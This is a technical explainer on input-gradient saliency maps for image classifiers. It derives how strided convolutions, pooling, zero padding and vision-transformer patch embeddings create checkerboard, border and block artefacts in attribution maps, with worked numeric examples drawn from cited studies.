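# Grid artefacts and spurious patterns in input-gradient saliency maps

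## What is an input-gradient saliency map, and which patterns appear in it?

An input-gradient saliency map is a picture, the same size as the input image, that shows how strongly each pixel affects one output of a neural network. Developers and auditors use these maps to explain the decisions of image classifiers, and they interpret bright regions as the ones that mattered to the classification. Many maps also contain grids, squares, bright edges or scattered dots that correspond to nothing in the image, which makes a map hard to use as an explanation unless the reader knows where those marks come from.

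An image classifier takes in pixel values and computes one score per class, the logit. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The input gradient is the derivative of one logit with respect to every pixel value. With $S_c(x)$ for the logit of class $c$ on image $x$, it is

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}.$$

Backpropagation, the algorithm used to compute derivatives during training, also computes all of these values in a single backward pass. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced the method for deep image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* and credited a similar technique to earlier work on Bayesian classification.

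### A two-pixel example

If an image has only two pixels and the score for "cat" is $S = 3x_1 - 0.5x_2 + 1$, the derivatives are 3 and −0.5 for every image. Brightening the first pixel by 0.1 raises the score by 0.3, while brightening the second by the same amount lowers it by 0.05. A map of the derivatives' absolute values therefore shows the first pixel six times as bright as the second.

Now let the image be (0.2, 0.8). The score is 0.6 − 0.4 + 1 = 1.2, so the first pixel contributes 0.6 and the second −0.4. In magnitude, the ratio of these contributions is 1.5, while the ratio of the gradients is 6. The gradient measures how a small change in each pixel would affect the score, not how much each pixel contributes to it, and much confusion about saliency maps comes from mixing up the two.

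A deep network is highly nonlinear, but near a given image $x_0$ its class score can be approximated by a linear function, $S_c(x) \approx w^\top x + b$, where $w$ is the gradient at $x_0$. The map displays $w$. Its large entries mark the pixels where a small change affects the score most, and Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to lie on the object. They tested this in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, where entrants had to draw a box around the object in each photograph. They took pixels above the 95th percentile of saliency as samples of the object's colours and pixels below the 30th as samples of the background, and a colour-segmentation algorithm used these samples to separate the two. With five guesses per image, the method failed on 46.4% of the test set, compared with 29.9% for the contest winner, which, unlike their network, was trained on the localisation task. The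 maps therefore carry information about where the object is, though the colour segmentation must account for part of the result.

### Why logits and not probabilities

One could differentiate the probability $P_c$ instead. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c \sum_{k \neq c} P_k \left( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x} \right).$$

The gradient is close to 0 when $P_c$ is near 0, because the factor in front is then near 0, and when $P_c$ is near 1, because every other $P_k$ is then near 0. This happens even where the logit depends strongly on the pixels. With two classes, the expression simplifies to $P(1-P)$ times the difference of the two logit gradients. The factor $P(1-P)$ is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.001 at 0.999.

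In that two-class case the factor is the same for every pixel, so rescaling each map to full brightness hides the shrinkage until rounding error dominates. Comparisons between images are distorted even before then. With many classes, the map also mixes in the gradients of the rival classes. Simonyan and colleagues gave a related reason for using logits when they synthesised images to maximise a class's output, since a probability can rise merely because the other classes' scores fall. Logits are now the usual choice, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) build them into their notation from the start in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods.

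Some descriptions refer to the gradient of the loss. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, does so once, although its formula uses the gradient of the class score. The two gradients differ. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss for class $c$ shrinks toward zero when $P_c$ is near 1, but not when $P_c$ is near 0.

### From derivatives to a picture

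The derivatives are signed numbers, three per pixel in a colour image, and must be converted to brightness. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that this step can greatly affect how a map looks to a viewer.

The main decision in drawing a saliency map is whether to keep the sign of each derivative. Handwritten digits are always white on black, so a positive derivative is evidence for the class and the sign is worth keeping. In photographs, the meaning of the sign depends on context, because a dark ball on a bright background gives negative derivatives where a white ball on a dark background gives positive ones. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer pictures from ImageNet photographs by taking absolute values. Taking absolute values also changes which patterns are visible, since a checkerboard of +1 and −1 becomes an even grey while a checkerboard of 1 and 0 stays a checkerboard.

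The map also depends on how the colour channels are combined. Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute derivative among the three channels. If a pixel's derivatives for red, green and blue are 2, −2 and 0.1, this rule gives 2, while a plain sum gives 0.1, so the pixel is bright in one map and nearly black in the other.

A few pixels usually have far larger derivatives than the rest, so without correction the map may look almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile, which puts about 500 pixels at full brightness in a map of 224 by 224 pixels. If most values are near 1 and a single one is 200, a typical pixel has 0.5% of full brightness without a cap and 20% with a cap at 5. Changing the cap alone can therefore make a faint grid appear or disappear.

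Simonyan and colleagues averaged ten maps from cropped and mirrored versions of each image. A grid fixed to the network's input frame falls on different parts of the photograph in different crops, so averaging can blur it unless the crops happen to line up with the grid's period.

### The layers behind the gradient

A convolution slides a small array of weights, called a filter, across its input. At each position it computes a weighted sum of the values under the filter, using the same weights each time. A 3-by-3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, nine for each channel (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*, lecture notes whose preface describes them as largely AI-written). Designers often pad the image with zeros so that the filter can also be centred on the outermost pixels.

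The stride is the number of pixels the filter moves between one output and the next. A stride of 2 halves the width and height, and the strides of successive layers multiply. The ImageNet network in *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) has one layer with stride 4 and three later ones with stride 2, so neighbouring positions in its deepest layers are 32 image pixels apart.

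Pooling also moves a window across its input, but has no weights to learn. Max pooling outputs the largest value in the window, and average pooling outputs the mean. Around 2014, a common setting was a window three pixels wide that moved two pixels at a time, so neighbouring windows overlapped. The ReLU, which sits between these layers, replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

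In the backward pass, each convolution layer applies a transposed convolution to the gradient, and each ReLU passes the gradient only where its forward-pass input was positive.

Vision transformers, a newer family of image networks, begin with a patch embedding. This layer cuts the image into non-overlapping squares, often 16 pixels on a side, and uses the same weights to map each square to a vector. This is equivalent to a convolution whose stride equals its filter width.

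### Methods that build on the gradient

Several attribution methods start from the input gradient and change it, partly in order to get cleaner pictures.

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, $x_i \cdot \partial S_c / \partial x_i$. In the two-pixel example it gives 0.6 and −0.4, the pixels' actual contributions. Smilkov and colleagues point out two side effects on photographs. A pixel with value zero always gets a value of zero in the map, so a black ball stays dark even if the classifier depends on it. A sharp edge in the photograph can also produce a sharp edge in the map where the gradient has none.

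SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient, repeats this $n$ times and averages:

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2).$$

SmoothGrad's inventors recommend a noise level $\sigma$ of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little change beyond 50 samples. Sarpong and Commey write the formula with absolute values inside the average, which makes it a different method. If a pixel's derivative is +1 in half of the noisy copies and −1 in the other half, the original gives 0 and the absolute version gives 1. The survey also shows that the signed average is the exact gradient of the network after Gaussian smoothing, while the absolute version is not the exact gradient of any function.

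Integrated Gradients addresses flat spots. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 between $x=0$ and $x=1$ and is flat afterwards. At $x=2$ the derivative is zero, although the input plainly made a difference. Their method picks a baseline $x'$, usually a black image, and adds up the gradients on the straight line from there to the input:

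$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the result is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, under mild conditions on $F$, the attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. This property is called completeness.

Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg and colleagues, changes the backward pass at every ReLU. Suppose three ReLUs have inputs 1, 2 and −1, and the gradients arriving from above are 0.4, −0.5 and 1.1. Ordinary backpropagation passes on 0.4, −0.5 and 0, because the third input is negative. Guided backpropagation also sets negative gradients to zero, so it passes on 0.4, 0 and 0. The images are much crisper, but they no longer show a true gradient, as the method's inventors note.

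Grad-CAM stops earlier. It carries the gradient back only as far as a late convolutional layer, whose outputs form a stack of small images, the feature maps $A^k$. For each feature map it averages the gradient over all $Z$ positions to get a weight, and then adds the maps up:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

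The result is coarse because a total stride of 32 reduces a 224-by-224-pixel image to about 7 by 7 values, which software then enlarges to the size of the original image.

On the two-pixel model, SmoothGrad returns the plain gradient, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline returns the same values as gradient times input. The methods in each pair give different results on real networks only because those networks are not linear.

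### The patterns

The finest regular pattern is the checkerboard, in which bright and dark pixels alternate with a period of two pixels. It is easy to miss when software shrinks the map to fit the screen. A coarser lattice consists of dots or lines that recur every 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels, sometimes with a finer checkerboard inside it. Square blocks have sharp, straight edges and differ from their neighbours in brightness or texture. All of these patterns are grid artefacts if their period follows the network's strides or patch size.

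Border lines are bright or dark strips along the edge of the image, often only a few pixels wide. Speckle consists of single pixels or small clumps that stand out and look randomly placed, with no regular spacing. It can cover a uniform patch of sky as readily as the object.

Unlike the other patterns, object outlines match something in the picture, with thin contours tracing the dog or the bowl. This makes the map look convincing, but the outlines may come from the photograph and depend little on the network, since a simple edge detector draws the same contours without using the classifier.

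### Where a pattern could come from

Some patterns may come from how the map is displayed. Resizing a map can turn a fine checkerboard into broad bands, and capping its values can make a faint texture visible. Patterns may also come from the architecture, because strides, pooling windows and patches treat pixel positions unequally in a regular way. Random initialisation is another possible source. Every filter starts out as random numbers, an untrained network already has an input gradient, and training may leave some of that randomness in place.

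The pattern may instead come from the learned function, in which case the network's output does depend on the marked pixels. Smilkov and colleagues left this possibility open for speckle, writing that the scattered pixels could be central to the decision or that the derivative could fluctuate meaninglessly over tiny distances. These possible causes can also act together, for instance if a stride sets the period of a grid and the learned weights set its strength.

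The last candidate is the training data, which may contain a shortcut feature, a cue that predicts the label in the training set but has no meaningful connection to the task. Birchfield deliberately created one by putting a white 5-by-5 square in the top-left corner of every training photograph of an automobile, but not in the photographs of cats. The network trained on these images reached 98.0% accuracy on a test set with the squares and 63.0% on one without them.

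Corrupted training data is a broader term that covers wrong labels, planted or accidental image patterns, and damaged pixels. Suppose a hospital scanner has a dead sensor element that leaves the same dark column in every scan. If the hospital uses that scanner for patients regardless of how ill they are, the column doesn't help predict illness, so the data are corrupted but the column is not a shortcut. If the scanner is in the intensive-care ward, the column predicts severe illness and is also a shortcut, like Birchfield's white square. Shortcuts also occur in undamaged photographs, for example when most pictures of cows show grass.

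## How do strides and pooling put a grid into a convolutional network's gradient?

A convolution with a stride of 2 uses some pixels in more outputs than it uses other pixels. Those pixels usually receive more gradient in the backward pass, and because the stride is the same everywhere, the difference repeats at a fixed spacing across the map. Pooling layers have a similar effect. The effect does not require any particular image content and is present before training.

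### The backward pass of a strided convolution

Take a single row of pixels $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$ and a filter whose array of weights, or kernel, is $(a, b, c)$. With a stride of 2 the outputs are

$$y_j = a\,x_{2j} + b\,x_{2j+1} + c\,x_{2j+2}.$$

Let $g_j$ be the gradient of the class score $S$ with respect to $y_j$, which the backward pass has already computed in the layers above. Pixel $x_1$ occurs only in $y_0$, so its gradient is $b g_0$. Pixel $x_2$ occurs in both $y_0$ and $y_1$, so its gradient is $c g_0 + a g_1$. Away from the ends of the row,

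$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{2n}} = a\,g_n + c\,g_{n-1}, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{2n+1}} = b\,g_n.$$

The same result comes from two simpler steps. The first inserts a zero between neighbouring gradients, which turns $(g_0, g_1, g_2)$ into $(g_0, 0, g_1, 0, g_2)$. The second slides the flipped kernel $(c, b, a)$ along this longer row, one position at a time. When $b$ lies over a gradient, $a$ and $c$ lie over zeros, and the sum is $b g_n$. When $b$ lies over a zero, $a$ and $c$ lie over gradients, and the sum is $c g_{n-1} + a g_n$. Together these steps are the transposed convolution. Kinoshita and Kiya (2020), in *Fixed Smooth Convolutional Layer for Avoiding Checkerboard Artifacts in CNNs*, give the gradient of a strided convolution in this form. Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, treats the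 inserted zeros as a known source of periodic artefacts and corrects for them when reconstructing images from a network's features.

If the gradient from the layer above is 1 at every position, even-numbered pixels get $a + c$ and odd-numbered pixels get $b$. The map therefore alternates with a period of two pixels unless $a + c = b$.

| Kernel | Even pixels ($a+c$) | Odd pixels ($b$) | Signed map | Map of absolute values |
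|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | grid | grid |
| (1, 2, 1) | 2 | 2 | flat | flat |
| (−1, 2, −1) | −2 | 2 | grid | flat |

Kinoshita and Kiya's general condition is that a kernel of any size must be the convolution of some other kernel with a block of equal weights as wide as the stride. For three weights and a stride of 2, convolving (1, 1) with any pair $(p, q)$ gives $(p, p+q, q)$, which is again the condition $a + c = b$. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this condition, and they argue that an optimisation algorithm will hardly ever satisfy it exactly. When they sent a constant gradient backward through the second layer of a small classifier, the result was a checkerboard.

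The condition is weaker than it looks, because it assumes a constant gradient from above, which is a simplification. If the $g_n$ vary independently around zero with a typical size of 1, the kernel (1, 2, 1) produces gradients with a typical size of $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.4$ on even pixels and 2 on odd ones. Even and odd pixels then have the same average in the signed map, but odd pixels are larger on average in the map of absolute values, so that map still has a grid.

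### Uneven overlap in two dimensions

Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, call the unequal counts "uneven overlap", which occurs whenever the stride does not divide the kernel's width. They mainly studied networks that generate images, which use transposed convolutions in the forward direction to enlarge a small picture, but they pointed out that the gradient of any convolutional layer is computed with the same operation.

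In two dimensions, the counts along the two axes multiply. A 3-by-3 kernel with equal weights and a stride of 2 covers pixels alternately twice and once along each axis. The four pixels in each 2-by-2 block therefore receive gradients in the ratio 4:2:2:1, so the largest is four times the smallest, compared with twice in one dimension.

Wider kernels produce weaker grids. The first layer of a ResNet, a widely used family of image classifiers, has a 7-by-7 kernel and a stride of 2. Along each axis, four of the seven weights reach the even positions and three reach the odd ones. If all the weights are equal, the four pixels in each 2-by-2 cell therefore receive gradient in the ratio 16:12:12:9. The brightest pixel gets 1.8 times as much gradient as the faintest, compared with 4 times for the 3-by-3 kernel.

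In an untrained network, the weights are independent random numbers around zero, so the sum of $n$ weights has a typical size proportional to $\sqrt{n}$. The expected ratios between the four positions are then 2:1.4:1.4:1 for the 3-by-3 kernel and 4:3.5:3.5:3 for the 7-by-7 one. Summing over 64 filters doesn't change these ratios, because it scales the typical size at all four positions by the same factor. Random weights alone should therefore give a visible grid after a 3-by-3 layer and a faint one after a 7-by-7 layer.

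### Grids without overlap

A kernel width divisible by the stride evens out how many weights touch each pixel, but the weights themselves can still differ. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give a small example with a 2-by-2 kernel, a stride of 2 and a 16-by-16 image. The windows do not overlap, so exactly one weight touches each pixel. Three of the weights are 1 and the fourth is −1. The gradient of the summed output is therefore 1 on three pixels of every 2-by-2 cell and −1 on the fourth, which forms a regular grid. Odena and colleagues found that layers with even overlap in image generators often learned kernels that produced similar, though milder, patterns.

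The extreme case is a 1-by-1 kernel with a stride of 2. It uses only one position in four, so the other three receive no gradient from it in the backward pass. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time*, point out that the common ResNet34 and ResNet50 both contain such layers. They reconstructed an image from the hidden activity of an untrained ResNet34 by following the gradient. The result was noisier than the one from a version of the network that shrinks its feature maps by bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of neighbouring values.

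The damage from the 1-by-1 layer depends on which layers run in parallel with it. A residual network is built from blocks, each of which adds the output of a few layers to a copy of its input carried by a separate path called the shortcut. If only the shortcut skips positions, the other path can still supply gradient to them. In the original ResNet50 as coded in Keras, a deep-learning library, both paths begin with a 1-by-1 convolution of stride 2 at three points in the network. At those points, three quarters of the incoming feature map has a gradient of exactly zero, whatever the weights are. The 3-by-3 and 7-by-7 layers nearer the image then partly fill the gaps, so the gradient there is no longer exactly zero in the final map.

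### Several layers, several periods

Strides multiply, so an alternating pattern that starts in a deeper feature map has a longer period in the image. A stride-2 layer applied directly to the image creates a pattern that repeats every 2 pixels. Neighbouring inputs to the next stride-2 layer are 2 image pixels apart, so its pattern repeats every 4 pixels, and that of a third stride-2 layer repeats every 8.

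The one-dimensional kernel (1, 1, 1) illustrates how the periods combine. With a constant gradient from above, one stride-2 layer produces 2, 1, repeating every two pixels. Passing that pattern backward through a second identical layer gives 3, 2, 3, 1, repeating every four pixels, and a third layer gives 4, 3, 5, 2, 5, 3, 4, 1, repeating every eight. This last pattern keeps the fine alternation, since its first, third, fifth and seventh values average twice as much as the others, but it also has a slower rise and fall. Its largest value is 5 times its smallest, or 25 times in two dimensions. A ResNet50 halves the resolution five times, so it can produce periods of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels.

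Odena and colleagues showed the same sequence in image generators. When the last two layers used transposed convolutions, the generated pictures had patterns with periods of 2 and 4 pixels. When only the last layer used one, only the 2-pixel pattern remained. The patterns disappeared when every layer instead enlarged the picture by copying pixels and then applied an ordinary convolution. With random weights, the first two designs already produced artefacts and the third produced none.

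Real classifiers rarely reach a factor of 25, because stride-1 convolutions between the strided layers smooth the pattern. Averaging each pair of neighbours turns 2, 1, 2, 1 into a constant. Summing three neighbours gives 4, 5, 4, 5, which reduces the ratio to 1.25 and swaps the bright and dark positions. Learned kernels are not pure averages, so part of the grid can remain. The finest grid comes from the first strided layer and is smoothed the least, because no other layer lies between that layer and the image.

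This may explain why hidden layers often look worse than the input. In ResNet34, Herdt and colleagues found strong checkerboards in DeepLift maps for hidden layers, while the map for the input image looked smooth. DeepLift is an attribution method that compares the network's activity with its activity on a baseline image. The wide first kernel could explain the difference, but they did not test this. A strided network may not show an obvious grid at the input.

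### Max pooling and average pooling

In max pooling, only the largest value in a window affects the output, so the backward pass sends it the entire gradient. Suppose a 2-by-2 window holds the values 1, 5, 2 and 3, and the gradient at its output is 0.8. The 5 gets 0.8 and the others get 0. Average pooling weights all four values equally, so each gets 0.2.

When its windows don't overlap, max pooling leaves one non-zero gradient entry in each window, at the position of the largest value. This position depends on the image, so the entries are evenly dense but irregularly spaced. They form a strict grid only where the largest values fall in the same corner of many neighbouring windows.

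When pooling windows overlap, the number of windows containing a pixel again depends on its position. In a max-pooling layer with 3-by-3 windows and a stride of 2, some pixels lie in four windows, some in two and some in one. If every pixel in a window is equally likely to be the largest, the average gradient over many images has the same 4:2:2:1 ratio.

Average pooling avoids this only if the window is as wide as the stride. Kinoshita and Kiya note that average pooling is itself a strided convolution with equal weights. With 3-by-3 windows and a stride of 2, it produces the same 4:2:2:1 ratio. When the window and stride match, all the pixels in a cell get the same gradient, but neighbouring cells can still differ and leave small squares.

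### Trained, untrained and average-pooled networks

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) measured where fine detail enters the gradient so they could design a filter to remove it. They used the Fourier transform to split each map into waves of different frequencies, averaged the strength of the waves at each frequency across all directions, and fitted a straight line to strength against frequency. The flatter this downward-sloping line is, the more fine detail the map has.

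In a trained ResNet50V2, the gradient in the deepest stage had no strong high-frequency pattern. Checkerboard-like patterns appeared after the backward pass crossed the first downsampling step, and high frequencies increased toward the image. An untrained copy followed nearly the same curve. The slope jumped at each downsampling step and stayed roughly stable through the other layers of a stage, but slopes from different stages are not comparable because the maps differ in size. The gradient of a network with average pooling had less fine detail and a weaker checkerboard. Muzellec and colleagues also reported in their conference slides that the effect accumulates over the depth of the model and that training does not reduce it.

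The close match between trained and untrained networks is good evidence that the architecture creates most of the fine detail. The evidence from this network is weaker for the further claim that max pooling is a primary source. In the Keras version of ResNet50V2, the "max pooling" between stages has a one-pixel window and a stride of 2, so it keeps one position in four without comparing any values. Keras 3 still does this, and the library TF-Slim uses the same one-pixel pooling in a function named "subsample", as its source on Code Climate shows. Only the pooling layer near the image, which has a 3-by-3 window, takes a maximum over several positions.

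Muzellec and colleagues label their layers as Keras does, so they probably used this version. If so, most of the jumps they attribute to max pooling come from plain subsampling in the shortcut and from the parallel 3-by-3 convolution with stride 2. The two grids are offset from each other. In each 2-by-2 cell, a convolution with equal weights gives 1 unit of gradient to the position that the shortcut keeps, 2 to each of its side neighbours and 4 to the diagonal one. If the shortcut adds 3 units to the position it keeps, the cell holds 4, 2, 2 and 4, which makes a chessboard pattern.

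The average-pooled network does not separate the causes either, because Muzellec and colleagues replaced both its strided convolutions and its max pooling. In layers that pool over a single pixel, the average equals the maximum, so switching to average pooling without changing the window size would have had no effect. The comparison does support the claim that downsampling by averaging produces less fine detail than downsampling by skipping pixels.

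The VGG16 experiments are a better test of max pooling because this network reduces resolution only by max pooling, with no strided convolutions. Here too, high-frequency detail in the gradient jumped at every pooling layer in both the trained and untrained versions, while the trained network's convolutions smoothed the gradient between jumps. Training reduced this detail slightly. Replacing max pooling with average pooling reduced it to below the level after ordinary convolutions. Reducing the pooling stride from 2 to 1 also lowered it, but increasing the stride to 4 made little difference.

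The slope of the frequency spectrum does not show whether a pattern is a grid or speckle. Lines every two pixels and isolated bright pixels both strengthen the high frequencies, and averaging over directions removes the sharp peaks that would identify a regular pattern. Muzellec and colleagues base their claim that the pattern is a checkerboard on pictures of the gradients.

### What the grid does to images made from gradients

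If a program repeatedly changes an image by following a network's gradient, any grid in that gradient builds up in the image. Odena and colleagues showed this with DeepDream, a program that changes a picture to strengthen the features a network detects in it. Severe artefacts built up when the network stayed at one position relative to the picture. Moving it to a different position at each step reduced them, because the gradient no longer favoured the same pixels every time. Some of the artefacts formed a regular checkerboard, and others formed a finer, less organised pattern. Odena and colleagues believed that max pooling caused the finer pattern. This fits max pooling's image-dependent routing, but they reported no separate test.

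In their other demonstration, they changed the network. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains a generator to make images and a discriminator to distinguish them from real ones. The generator learns from the gradient of the discriminator's output with respect to the generated image, which is an input gradient. The generated images had a strong pattern with a period of two pixels when the discriminator's first layer was a stride-2 convolution, but only a very mild one when it was an ordinary convolution. The difference appeared only in some cases, when the generator's design neither favoured nor suppressed checkerboards. The results are sample images without measurements, but they are direct evidence that a first-layer stride can put a grid of the expected period into the gradient.

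### Lines along the border

Zero padding weakens the gradient at the edge of the map. In a row of pixels with the kernel (1, 1, 1), a stride of 1 and one zero added at each end, an interior pixel lies under three windows, while the first and last pixels lie under two. In two dimensions, with a 3×3 kernel of ones and a constant gradient from the layer above, an edge pixel gets two thirds of the interior value and a corner pixel gets four ninths. The rest of the gradient falls on the padding, and the software discards it. Each further layer of this kind widens the weakened strip by one position.

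A stride can also make opposite edges differ. Take a row of eight pixels with one zero at each end, and again use the kernel (1, 1, 1), now with a stride of 2. The last window covers pixels 6 to 8, and the next one would stick out beyond the padded row, so the zero on the right goes unused. The gradients are

$$1,\ 2,\ 1,\ 2,\ 1,\ 2,\ 1,\ 1.$$

The last pixel would have received 2 if the pattern had continued. With nine pixels, the final window includes the right-hand zero, and the gradients are symmetric: 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1. In an image of even width and height, the irregular pixels form a line along the right and bottom edges.

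Alsallakh, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Debugging the Internals of Convolutional Networks*, showed that ResNet-50, a standard model, leaves one column of padding on the right and one row at the bottom unused at every downsampling layer when its input images are 224 by 224 pixels. The sizes are then 224, 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7, so each of the five downsampling steps starts from an even number. If the images are 225 pixels wide and high, the sizes become 225, 113, 57, 29, 15 and 8, every step starts from an odd number, and the network uses its padding on all sides. A single irregular row in a deep layer corresponds to a wider strip of the image, up to about 16 pixels for the last of the five steps.

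Uneven padding also affects the weights. Alsallakh and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 at each size and averaged the 3-by-3 kernels in each layer. At 224 pixels, the mean kernels of the stride-2 layers were lopsided because they cover padding zeros at the top and left more often than at the bottom and right. At 225 pixels, this asymmetry disappeared. Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, found similar drops in symmetry in other networks, mostly at or near downsampling layers, but not in VGG networks, whose convolutions all have a stride of 1. A lopsided kernel changes the strength of the border line, since the last pixel gets only $c$, while the corresponding pixels farther in get $a + c$.

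Padding can also mark the border during the forward pass, because the zeros form an artificial edge around the image that later layers respond to. In the 2021 study, lines appeared near the boundaries of an object detector's deeper feature maps when the input was random noise, which had no edges there. These experiments concern feature maps and weights, not saliency maps. However, a changed feature map changes which ReLUs are active, and therefore which paths the gradient can take. Such lines can plausibly carry over into the input gradient, where they may be brighter or darker than their surroundings.

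## Why do vision transformers and Grad-CAM maps show blocks?

Vision transformers and Grad-CAM can both produce maps made of squares, but for different reasons. In a transformer's input gradient, the squares are the patches that the first layer cuts the image into. In a Grad-CAM map, they are the cells of a small feature map enlarged to the size of the image.

### The gradient inside one patch

An image of 224 by 224 pixels with 16-pixel patches has a grid of 14 by 14, or 196, patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which form a vector $x_p$ for patch $p$. The patch embedding multiplies this vector by a matrix $E$, the same for every patch, and adds a bias $b$ and a vector $r_p$ that encodes the patch's position:

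$$z_p = E x_p + b + r_p.$$

The result $z_p$ is the patch's token. The later layers use the patch only through its token, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_p} = E^\top g_p, \qquad g_p = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial z_p}.$$

Each row of $E$ has 768 entries and can be drawn as a 16 by 16 pixel colour image, called a filter. The formula adds these filters together, using the entries of $g_p$ as weights. Every patch of the map is therefore a mixture of the same filters, and only the weights differ between patches. This operation is the transposed convolution of the previous section with a kernel as wide as its stride, so each pixel lies in only one window.

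Take a row of eight pixels with two patches of four, and let the filters be (1, 1, 1, 1) and (−3, −1, 1, 3). If the token gradients are (2, 0.5) on the left and (1, 0.5) on the right, the pixel gradients are

$$0.5,\ 1.5,\ 2.5,\ 3.5 \;\big|\; -0.5,\ 0.5,\ 1.5,\ 2.5.$$

The values rise by 1 from pixel to pixel inside each patch and drop by 4 at the border. The gradients of the two adjacent pixels at the border need not match, because they come from different columns of $E$ and different token gradients. If both patches have the token gradient (2, 0.5), the row repeats 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and still drops by 3 at the border.

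The grid can therefore appear as squares of different brightness, where token gradients differ in size, or as a texture that repeats in every patch. The texture depends on the filters. If the entries of $g_p$ vary independently with the same typical size, a pixel's typical gradient is proportional to the length of its column in $E$. In an untrained network with 768 random weights per column, these lengths differ by only about 3%, so the texture should be very faint before training. Trained filters can be stronger in some parts of the patch than in others, which would make the texture visible.

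### Not flat, and not separate

The gradient can vary within a patch. In the small example, it is uniform only if the second filter gets a weight of zero. ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, has 768 filters for the 768 values in a patch. If those filters are linearly independent, any pattern of pixel gradients can occur inside a patch. A patch may still look uniform in the plotted map, for instance after the gradient is averaged over the colour channels.

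It would also be wrong to think that the network computes each patch's gradient separately from the others. Self-attention, the operation that mixes tokens, has the form $Y = A X W$ in its simplest version. The rows of $X$ are the tokens, $W$ is a learned matrix, and $A_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. With $A$ held fixed, the gradient reaching token $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial X_j} = \sum_i A_{ij}\, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial Y_i}\, W^\top,$$

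which collects gradient from every token that gives token $j$ some weight. Since $A$ itself depends on all the tokens, the full gradient has further terms that link the patches. A standard vision transformer also computes its class scores from an extra "class token" that contains no pixels. The patches can affect this token only through attention, so without attention the input gradient would be zero everywhere.

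Attention changes the token gradients $g_p$ but doesn't smooth the patch borders, because the last step of the backward pass still multiplies each gradient by the same $E^\top$.

### The patch grid in practice

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, compared maps from a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16. They fine-tuned all three ImageNet-pretrained models in the same way on Pascal VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 object categories. The transformer's maps consistently had a visible patchwise structure, which they did not report for the ResNets. They attributed this structure to the patch embedding, but wrote that gradients are "computed independently within each patch", when only the final multiplication by $E^\top$ is independent for each patch.

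Their maps show how each pixel of a training image affects that image's influence on the prediction for a test image, rather than the gradient of a logit. The influence score is the cosine similarity between the two images' loss gradients with respect to the network's weights. The training pixels also enter directly into the loss gradient for $E$, which adds a term to the formula for a patch. This term again applies the same filters to every patch, so the argument about borders still holds.

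The patches remained visible even though Bacha and George had applied SmoothGrad with 20 noisy copies. The formula predicts this because $E$ is the same for every copy, so the average is $E^\top$ times the average token gradient. Averaging can steady the weights of the mixture but cannot move the patch borders. The evidence is limited to example pictures, with no measurement of how strong the grid is.

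### Which part of the gradient carries the grid?

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, divide the gradient of a transformer into two parts. They write each layer as $F(X) = L(X)X + B$, where $L(X)$ is a linear operation whose weights depend on the input. In self-attention, for example, $L(X)$ contains the attention weights. The product rule then gives

$$D_X F = L(X) + \big(D_X L(X)(\cdot)\big)X.$$

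They call $L(X)$ the effective transformation. The other term, the operator variation, measures how the output changes because the weights depend on the input.

A one-variable example shows why the weight is treated separately from the gradient. Let $F(x) = w(x)\,x$ with $w(x) = 2 + 0.01\sin(1000x)$. The derivative is $w(x) + 10x\cos(1000x)$. Near $x = 1$, the weight stays between 1.99 and 2.01, but its small ripple produces the second term, which swings between about −10 and 10 and dominates the gradient.

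Wróbel and colleagues attribute unstable, fine-grained detail to the operator variation, but they attribute the grid to the effective transformation, where they say patch embedding and attention produce patterns that are stable across inputs. The algebra supports their claim about the patch embedding. $E$ does not depend on the image, so its operator variation is zero, and discarding that term in every layer leaves $E^\top$ in place.

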